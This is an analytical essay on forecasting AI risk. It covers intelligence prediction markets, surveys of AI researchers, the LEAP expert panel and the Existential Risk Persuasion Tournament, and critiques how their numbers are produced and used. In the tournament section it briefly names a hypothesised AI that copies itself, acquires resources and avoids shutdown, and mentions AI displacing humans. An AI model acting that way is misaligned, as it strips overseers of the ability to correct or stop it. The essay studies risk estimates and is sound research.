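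The choice of score affects this comparison. Stastny and Lehner's main figures are plain gaps between forecast and outcome, which reward exaggeration, unlike Brier scores, which square the gaps. Someone who always says 0 or 100 per cent and is right 70 per cent of the time has an average gap of 30 points, against 50 for someone who always says 50, but a worse Brier score (0.30 against 0.25). The market clearly beats the readers' own first forecasts on plain gaps (30 points against 37), but its lead almost disappears on Brier scores. It beats the reports on both measures.

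Mandel's other criticism is that the readers could not keep their own opinions out of their reading. They wrote down a personal forecast just before they estimated, on the same scale, what the report implied. Their forecasts and their readings had a correlation of 0.52. Across the five readers, the accuracy of the forecasts and the accuracy of the readings had a correlation of 0.98. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

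That goes too far, because two forecasts that both track the truth will resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. The 0.98 figure comes from only five people, who answered different sets of questions, and anyone who drew a hard set would tend to score badly on both measures. If the readings had simply been the readers' own opinions, they would not have been so much less accurate. Mandel attributes the drop to the difficulty of the task. That may be right, but the data cannot rule out that poor forecasts in the reports caused it.

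The reports were so vague that on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, two readers of the same report inferred probabilities at least 50 percentage points apart. Misreadings like that have had consequences. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recounts how, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". They meant that its chances were not too good, but Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean something better. Since 2015, US standards have tied such phrases to probability ranges, but Ciocca and colleagues consider these too wide to help much, because "likely" can mean anything from 55 to 80 per cent.

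An official who wanted a number was therefore better off using the market's than trying to infer one from a report. The study doesn't show whether the report's writers would have done worse than the market if someone had asked them for numbers. The reports were useful for more than their forecasts. In 37 cases a reader moved their own forecast away from what the report implied, and 32 of those changes were improvements, apparently because the report's analysis had helped the reader see why its conclusion was wrong.

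Mandel suggests a fairer test in which market traders and analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions. Some analysts would use the approved phrases, which researchers would convert to numbers, and others would give numbers directly. Even if the market clearly won, differences in working conditions might explain the result. Traders volunteer, pick their questions, decide when to answer and learn how they did, while analysts writing reports mostly answer what their managers assign, under much greater pressure not to be wrong.

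The market's calibration is a bigger concern for anyone hoping to use its prices as a trigger for action. The event happened on only 4 of the 15 questions priced between 60 and 80 per cent, and on 4 of the 35 priced between 20 and 40 per cent. A rule requiring action at prices of 60 to 80 per cent would have produced a false alarm about three times in four. The forecasts inferred from the reports were even less well calibrated, and both sets greatly overstated the chance that something would happen.

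Stastny and Lehner had no firm explanation but suspected that the questions were unusually hard. Part of the reason may be that intelligence reports concentrate on what could go wrong, so questions taken from them are often about upheavals that mostly never happen. Mandel found the same pattern in the readers' own forecasts and linked it to people neglecting how rare such events are. Questions about AI disasters would tend to produce the same mistake. The samples are small, and the prices date from soon after each question opened, but the results are a reason to check any platform's calibration on alarming questions in particular before basing a rule on its forecasts.

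### Why officials hardly used the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022 to find out why the two projects had so little effect. All of them knew the market or ACE firsthand. Their employers had included the intelligence agencies, the armed forces, Congress and the State Department, and their jobs had ranged from regional analyst to national security adviser. Half had spent 12 years or more in government.

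Fifteen of the 25 interviewees pointed to bureaucratic politics. No office was in charge of getting the agencies to adopt new analytical methods, and, as one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Analysts gained nothing by citing the market and might lose by it. The market gave a junior analyst's trade the same weight as a senior one's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. It also put numbers on record that managers could later hold against someone.

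Fourteen interviewees (56 per cent) said that decision-makers were not interested. One argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. That is true unless the decision's break-even point lies between the two figures. The platforms' designers had not chosen questions with break-even points in mind. Another interviewee complained that forecasting tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

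Twelve of the 25 respondents (48 per cent) said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst had assumed the platforms were for bored colleagues without a real job.

Only two people blamed the difficulty of using the platforms, and only two blamed the lack of explanation behind the forecasts. But few had used the forecasts much, and Samotin and colleagues suggest that people might have complained more about such things if they had. The small number of complaints may therefore do little to weaken the objection that officials cannot rely on a price without reasons. When asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method. Others wanted to know who had taken part, how accurate earlier forecasts had been or what evidence lay behind the number.

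The percentages are a rough guide at best. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage. The researchers sorted these answers under five headings of their own and counted many under more than one. They also found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own academic contacts. Samotin and colleagues say it is unclear how this would bias opinions about the causes, but people attached to a tool will probably blame its neglect on the bureaucracy rather than the tool.

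The interviewees mainly recommended finding a senior champion, such as an under-secretary with a budget, because analysts would start supplying the crowd's forecast if someone in that position asked to see it. One interviewee thought that including some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the president's daily intelligence summary, would encourage other offices to use the platform. Another thought that a few accurate forecasts that had affected senior officials' decisions would help more than any study of accuracy. Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. This resembles the arrangement in which officials must respond to a forecast as a formal input. Opponents of the rule predicted that analysts would treat it as a formality.

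Ten people wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to run a new platform, and eight chose the National Intelligence Council, which had previously given up the market. Half of the 18 who expressed a view wanted only an unclassified platform, and another third wanted both a classified and an unclassified one. Everybody wanted to include allies. One interviewee suggested taking questions from the National Security Strategy so that analysts would feel the questions mattered, and another suggested basing them on the National Security Council's requests.

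Ciocca and colleagues reach similar conclusions and also report 25 interviews. Their study is not independent confirmation, because Horowitz worked on both studies and one interviewee's remark about allies appears in both in nearly the same words.

### Cosmic Bazaar, Foretell and INFER

Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. It is an unclassified prediction poll on geopolitical events, open to civil servants, diplomats and intelligence analysts across the government. By April 2021 it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, and by that November they had made 19,000 forecasts. Participation is voluntary and anonymous, and the only reward is a place in the rankings. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, confident forecasts score higher than cautious ones when they are right and lower when they are wrong.

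Many of Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters are officials, so the crowd's forecasts can reach them without being cited in a report. Ciocca and colleagues suggest the platform as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many people use it. But the American market had averaged 19,000 forecasts a year for a decade, and its results still went almost unread. High participation shows that officials enjoy forecasting, but it is weak evidence that ministers act on the results.

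The questions officials care about are often too broad and too distant to score, so Foretell, a think-tank project, broke scenarios about AI and US–China tension into measurable signs. Its staff wrote three scenarios for the next five years. In one, the United States and China remain in a tense economic and military balance. In another, tensions ease while a global AI industry grows. In the third, globalisation breaks down and countries develop AI separately. Axios reports that, in preliminary findings, the two most likely outcomes both involved rising tension and more Pentagon spending on AI research.

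A made-up example shows how this works and why it might not distinguish between two of the scenarios. Suppose the staff think the three scenarios equally likely, and judge that Pentagon spending on AI research would rise with 80 per cent probability under the tense balance, 80 per cent under the breakdown and 20 per cent if tensions eased. If spending does rise, the probability of eased tensions falls from 33 per cent to 11 (0.2 divided by the total of 1.8), and the other two scenarios rise to 44 per cent each. More spending figures won't help distinguish those two, because a rise is equally likely under both. Figures for trade between the two countries might, since trade should stay higher under a tense balance than in a breakdown.

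In such a scheme, the crowd forecasts only the signs. Staff judge how strongly each sign points to a scenario, and nobody scores those judgements. If an agency used the same method for AI catastrophe, the crowd might estimate next year's number of serious AI incidents very accurately, but a few staff members would still decide how much a rise in incidents should add to the estimated risk of disaster. Nobody else could check the result unless they published those judgements.

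Foretell developed into INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risks), which brought the National Intelligence Council back into crowd forecasting. Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced the council's plans in autumn 2021. The public platform opened in February 2022, run by the University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs. Its first questions covered AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change. The laboratory was to pass the results to officials working on American competitiveness in science and technology. The plan also included two more platforms for government staff, to open later that year.

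| Platform | Who forecasts | Questions | Intended route to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market (2010–2020) | Staff and contractors with top-secret clearance | World events of interest to the agencies | Analysts cite prices in their reports |
| Cosmic Bazaar (from 2020) | British officials and some allies | Geopolitical events | Officials take part themselves |
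| Foretell (INFER's predecessor) | About 1,000 members | Short-term signs of scenarios written by staff | Published findings |
| INFER (public platform from 2022) | Researchers, students and other members of the public, with government platforms planned | Trends in AI and other technologies | The laboratory passes on results |

INFER's organisers decided who should receive the forecasts before the crowd started work. This improved on the American market, although officials can still leave the forecasts unread. Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74 per cent. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, given how the researchers found their interviewees.

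### The 2024 proposal

In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urged the incoming US administration to try crowd forecasting again. The memo attributes the earlier projects' weak influence to internal politics and to the questions they asked forecasters. IARPA wanted to measure how accurate crowds were, which requires many questions that are easy to write and settle, and these are seldom the questions that most concern policymakers.

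Under the proposal, the Director of National Intelligence's office would hire a federally funded research centre, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center or the RAND Forecasting Initiative, to run a pilot. People at the National Security Council, the Defense Department or other departments would help write the questions, including questions about what a proposed policy would achieve. The forecasts would then go into regular briefings, with dashboards showing the reasons behind them and where forecasters disagreed. Officials could request a forecast through a simple procedure. The federation also hopes crowd forecasts would bring out concerns that people hesitate to raise in front of their superiors.

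Most of the memo's proposals address the complaints that Samotin and colleagues had collected. They do less about the problem that ended the classified market. That market already worked when its funding ended, and lacked only a permanent owner. A research centre can run a pilot for years without any agency agreeing to pay for it afterwards. The memo does not ask for a law requiring such a project, though one interviewee had warned that none survives without one.

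The memo opens with an argument from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who had presented ACE to prospective research teams when he was at IARPA. He says the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so making relevant forecasts one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. This estimate holds only if each extra point of accuracy makes a mistaken war one point less likely, and a more accurate forecast has no value if it doesn't change a decision.

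The federation's most useful suggestion may therefore be to review how forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out. After ten years and 190,000 forecasts on the classified market, the best available measure of its influence is one interviewee's guess at the number of citations.

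## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Forecasters on the intelligence agencies' platforms answered questions whose outcomes would soon be known. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction that way, so most published estimates of the risk from AI come from surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the largest of its kind at the time, the median estimate of this risk was about 5 per cent. The result is good evidence that concern is common in the field but much weaker evidence of how big the risk is, because changes in wording that should hardly matter change the answers a lot.

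### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025) reports that 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people answered, or 15 per cent. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. In a pilot, researchers offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than those offered nothing, so the team offered everyone $50, or a charity donation of the same value, for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

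Each respondent got one of three extinction questions, chosen at random. All three were about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they varied in the cause they named, and one added a time limit. Every respondent also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The means for the three extinction questions come from an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

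| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The same 1,321 answers have a mean of 16 per cent and a median of 5, so people can choose which figure to quote depending on whether they want to alarm or calm a committee.

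The questions behind both figures covered permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody, as well as extinction, so neither figure is strictly a forecast of extinction. In *FAQ* (2025), Grace lists this as one of the survey's real limitations. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and she thinks shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

### How far wording moves the answers

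Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet people asked about loss of control gave a higher average probability than people asked about AI advances in general. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is probably not due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.2 points and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. The gap may arise because naming a particular cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

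The same respondents averaged between 14 and 19 per cent when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, but 9 per cent for "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to divide probability among five outcomes. This is odd, because respondents to the five-outcome question were told to assume that the advanced AI would exist, which should if anything have raised the number.

Questions about timing produced a much larger inconsistency. Grace and her colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

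Grace and colleagues don't know why the task and occupation questions produced dates 69 years apart. The task question alone told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which the task question did not. Either difference might explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that they explain all of it. The task date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and that much smaller shift was one of the main findings.

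Even the form of answer requested affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being possible, and half gave the chance for a given year. Adamczewski (2024) reports the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked how long it would take for the chance for all tasks to reach 50 per cent, but the median was only 30 per cent when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

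Adamczewski merged the task and occupation answers, took medians instead of means, and got a 50 per cent date of 2073, though he has little confidence that medians are the better choice here. His more useful finding is that the respondents disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1 per cent, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60 per cent. He also found that people had reported the 2047 result far more widely than the 2116 one.

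The largest wording effect comes from a separate study of college graduates by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way.

Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. She says that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that AI researchers who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher numbers, whereas practice with small probabilities should have lowered them. Her typing argument is evidence that people didn't enter the wrong number, but it doesn't show that they had a number in mind before she asked. A numerate person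 may write "5 per cent" just to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

How much this matters depends on the decision. In the earlier hypothetical example, compulsory security and testing broke even at a 2 per cent chance of disaster and a long halt at 25 per cent. Every median and mean in the table lies between those points, so an official would reach the same three decisions using any of them. An estimate a million times lower would rule out even the cheap inspections.

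### The 85 per cent who did not answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their opinions from those who don't. Here the worst-case range is too wide to be useful. If 15 per cent of those invited respond, and 47 per cent of them put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7 to 92 per cent, depending on what the non-respondents think.

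A more realistic test is to calculate the true share of worried researchers (those who say 10 per cent or more) under different levels of response bias. If they were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be 31 per cent instead of 47. For the true share to be 5 per cent, they would have to be 17 times as likely to answer. Nothing known about the survey suggests a bias of that size.

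The median is more sensitive to response bias. On the five-outcome question, 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. If those people were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be 50 per cent, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5 per cent.

Response rates did differ by about that much between some groups. The team looked up 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't, and found that industry researchers were 61 per cent as common among those who had answered as among those who hadn't. This imbalance probably had little effect on the results, since the median extinction estimate was 5 per cent in both industry and academia. People in Asia were also less likely to answer, and researchers who had studied there gave higher estimates, so correcting for that would raise the result. But the team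 could compare only traits it could look up, which did not include opinions about AI risk.

Grace's best evidence that the headline figure did not come from people already worried about AI is the response of those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent. Few people quit because they objected to the questions, since 95 per cent of those who started answering finished.

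Grace has only a little evidence about researchers who saw a survey about the future of AI, thought it was silly and deleted the email. In 2024 she offered people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

A 2019 survey by a different team also suggests that the median is less stable than its repetition in Grace's surveys implies. The team invited 2,652 researchers, of whom 524 took part, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents had, on average, published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. In the hypothetical example, 2 per cent is exactly the break-even point for compulsory security and testing.

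Grace ran her survey again in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the results were coming soon, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 answers as the latest from a large expert survey. Researchers gave those answers less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and plans to question the same panel for three years to keep the results current. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the surveys as monthly. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025, alongside 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The largest group, 97 people, worked at policy think tanks, and the rest were economists or worked in industry. LEAP's experts are therefore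 a different mix of people from those in Grace's survey.

The institute described three possible states of AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked what share of panellists would eventually say that each one best matched reality. In the panel's first report, it mistakenly presented the answers as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to see a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error.

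The share of a panel expected to judge progress rapid can differ widely from the probability that it will be rapid. Someone who answers 23 per cent may be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23 per cent of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. Or they may see a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so rapid that everybody agrees. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording, as a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) acknowledges. An official who had copied the original sentence into a briefing would have reported a forecast that the panel had not made.

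In 2025 the panel's experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey answered a similar but stricter question, in which the AI had to work without further human input. They gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could solve a problem of this kind within 27 years.

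The panel's experts seem to have expected faster progress, although their looser question may explain part of the difference. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid progress up to 2030.

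| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If a forecaster who holds the median view in both columns moves 20 percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid, her overall estimate for 2100 rises by 1.6 points (a fifth of the difference between 2 and 10). A government that relied on last year's estimate could therefore be using a noticeably outdated figure, even if nobody had changed their mind about how dangerous any given AI system would be.

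The panel also forecast smaller disasters, and these forecasts can be checked later. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by then. Superforecasters have been much less worried than AI experts about extinction, so the two groups' agreement on smaller harms is more useful to officials than either group's forecast alone.

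*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the institute repeated a question, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions lets the institute see how opinions change, but it can't tell whether the newer forecasts are more accurate until the questions are resolved.

The institute also surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public, according to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey separates how fast AI will improve from what would then happen to growth, productivity, inequality and the share of people in work. A finance ministry needs this distinction because an economist who forecasts little extra growth may doubt that AI will become powerful, or may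 expect powerful AI but doubt that it will change the economy much, and the two views call for different preparations.

### Citing a number and deciding by it

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago helped write the economists' survey, so at least one public institution has helped produce these forecasts, though this does not commit the bank to anything. A forecast affects a decision only if a different number would have led to a different action, and people can quote a forecast in a speech, hearing or report even when it has no effect on what anyone does.

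The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, much of it advice to US policymakers, shows how a report can cite survey results and still mislead readers about them. It gives both of the dates for automation from the survey by Grace and colleagues, but explains the later one by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues had told respondents to both questions to "Think feasibility, not adoption", though they allow that some people may have ignored the instruction. Still, a policymaker reading the RAND summary would conclude that researchers expect decades of slow adoption, when the gap between the dates may be mostly due to the wording of the questions.

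RAND's advice on how to use the forecast dates is better than its account of them. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to use forecasts to build scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". Similarly, defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. With this approach, it hardly matters whether the median is 2047 or 2116, as long as an early date is plausible enough to plan for.

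Governments also act without waiting for a forecast. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. The panel's answers didn't prompt the order, as the institute had only just finished collecting them.

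Grace thinks the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and that it makes a case for serious investigation. She is right despite all the weaknesses described above, since even a strong response bias would leave a large minority of researchers worried. She also advises against acting on the exact figures. A legislator can fairly cite the survey in support of funding research or holding an inquiry, but a law that took effect at an estimated risk of 5 per cent would depend on which of four questions the drafters had chosen.

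## A tournament on existential risk and the limits of track records

The researchers in Grace's survey spent about 16 minutes on their answers and gained nothing by being right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months forecasting and debating for prize money. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Hardly anyone changed their mind, and the outcomes known so far don't show which group is closer to the truth about extinction.

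### Four months of paid argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they debated 59 questions, on subjects from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. The tournament counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, and the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe.

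Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later argued with the other group. Each team wrote up the main reasons for its members' forecasts.

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions with answers in 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. They also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a further bonus for people who predicted others well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

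### Predicting the other forecasters

Dates after 2030 were too far off for the organisers to score forecasts against outcomes, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each person gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. The closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher the person's score.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why asking teams to predict each other's answers might reward accuracy. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, its best prediction of their answer is the most accurate answer it can find. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on questions with real outcomes. They randomly assigned some people to predict other forecasters' answers and some to predict the events themselves under a proper scoring rule. The two groups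 were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

The method is harder to trust on extinction. A participant who privately believes the risk is 10 per cent, but expects superforecasters to say 0.5 per cent, earns most by predicting 0.5 per cent, whether or not the superforecasters are right. In the tournament, superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may come partly from familiarity with each other's views.

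The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who predicted others' views well also gave lower estimates of every kind of extinction risk. If people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at predicting events, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This could be a sign of poor judgement, or these participants may just have had friends who were also worried.

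Another problem with repeating the tournament is that the answers might converge without anyone having learned anything about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the first results are now public. Anyone paid to predict the next group's median can start from 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent and adjust a little.

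### The spread of answers

Narayanan and Kapoor give the following figures for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter answered at or below | 0.25% | close to 0 |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter answered at or above | 12% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but the experts' own upper and lower quartiles differ by a factor of 48. Being an AI expert is therefore a fairly weak predictor of the number someone will give.

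The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. People easily confuse these figures with the ones for AI. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls 6 and 1 per cent as the answers about AI.

Karger and colleagues are puzzled that so few people changed their views after four months of discussion. If participants had weighed evidence as probability theory recommends, the two sides should have moved closer together on learning that capable people disagreed. The researchers suspect that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since no result would come soon enough to embarrass them if they were wrong. They support this by noting that the participants most worried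 about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

The format may also have contributed. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describe waiting a week or more for replies from near-anonymous teammates, and one wished for calls instead of comment threads. Another commenter says that 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to preventing extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

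### Why they disagreed

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute investigated the disagreement with a smaller group in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants, so their answers can't be taken as representative of AI experts in general.

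Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12. The worried group's median fell from 25 per cent to 20, but the sceptics' arguments had little to do with that. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

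Each side could summarise the other's case well, so lack of effort does not seem to explain the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

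The reduction is small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying that the sceptics gave it something like a 1 per cent chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Since they already expected no such finding, its absence would barely change their estimate.

Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half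 the population and very low well-being.

The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People with similar training in the same organisation can look at the same data and reach very different conclusions.

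### The first results

The tournament's 59 questions, many with several parts, produced 172 forecasts, and 38 of these had known outcomes by mid-2025. On four that measured AI progress, both groups had underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

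| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the results were independent, someone with no initial preference should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. The results clearly aren't independent, since language models improved faster than expected, which probably affected all four. The evidence still favours the experts, but by much less than 65 to 1.

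Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than simply extending current trends.

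The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 forecasts and views on any long-term risk, so the most accurate participants were about as worried as the others.

Even if the experts understand the pace of AI better, that would settle only part of the dispute. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked both groups to assume that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose to 1 per cent and the experts' to 6 per cent, which still left a sixfold gap.

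More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor called the tournament the best exercise of its kind but thought governments should ignore its estimates of extinction risk. They argue that governments owe the public reasons for restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can show the estimates to be reliable. They say a forecaster can convince a doubter by pointing to similar past events, deriving the probability from a trusted theory, or having a good record, but they think none of these works for extinction risk.

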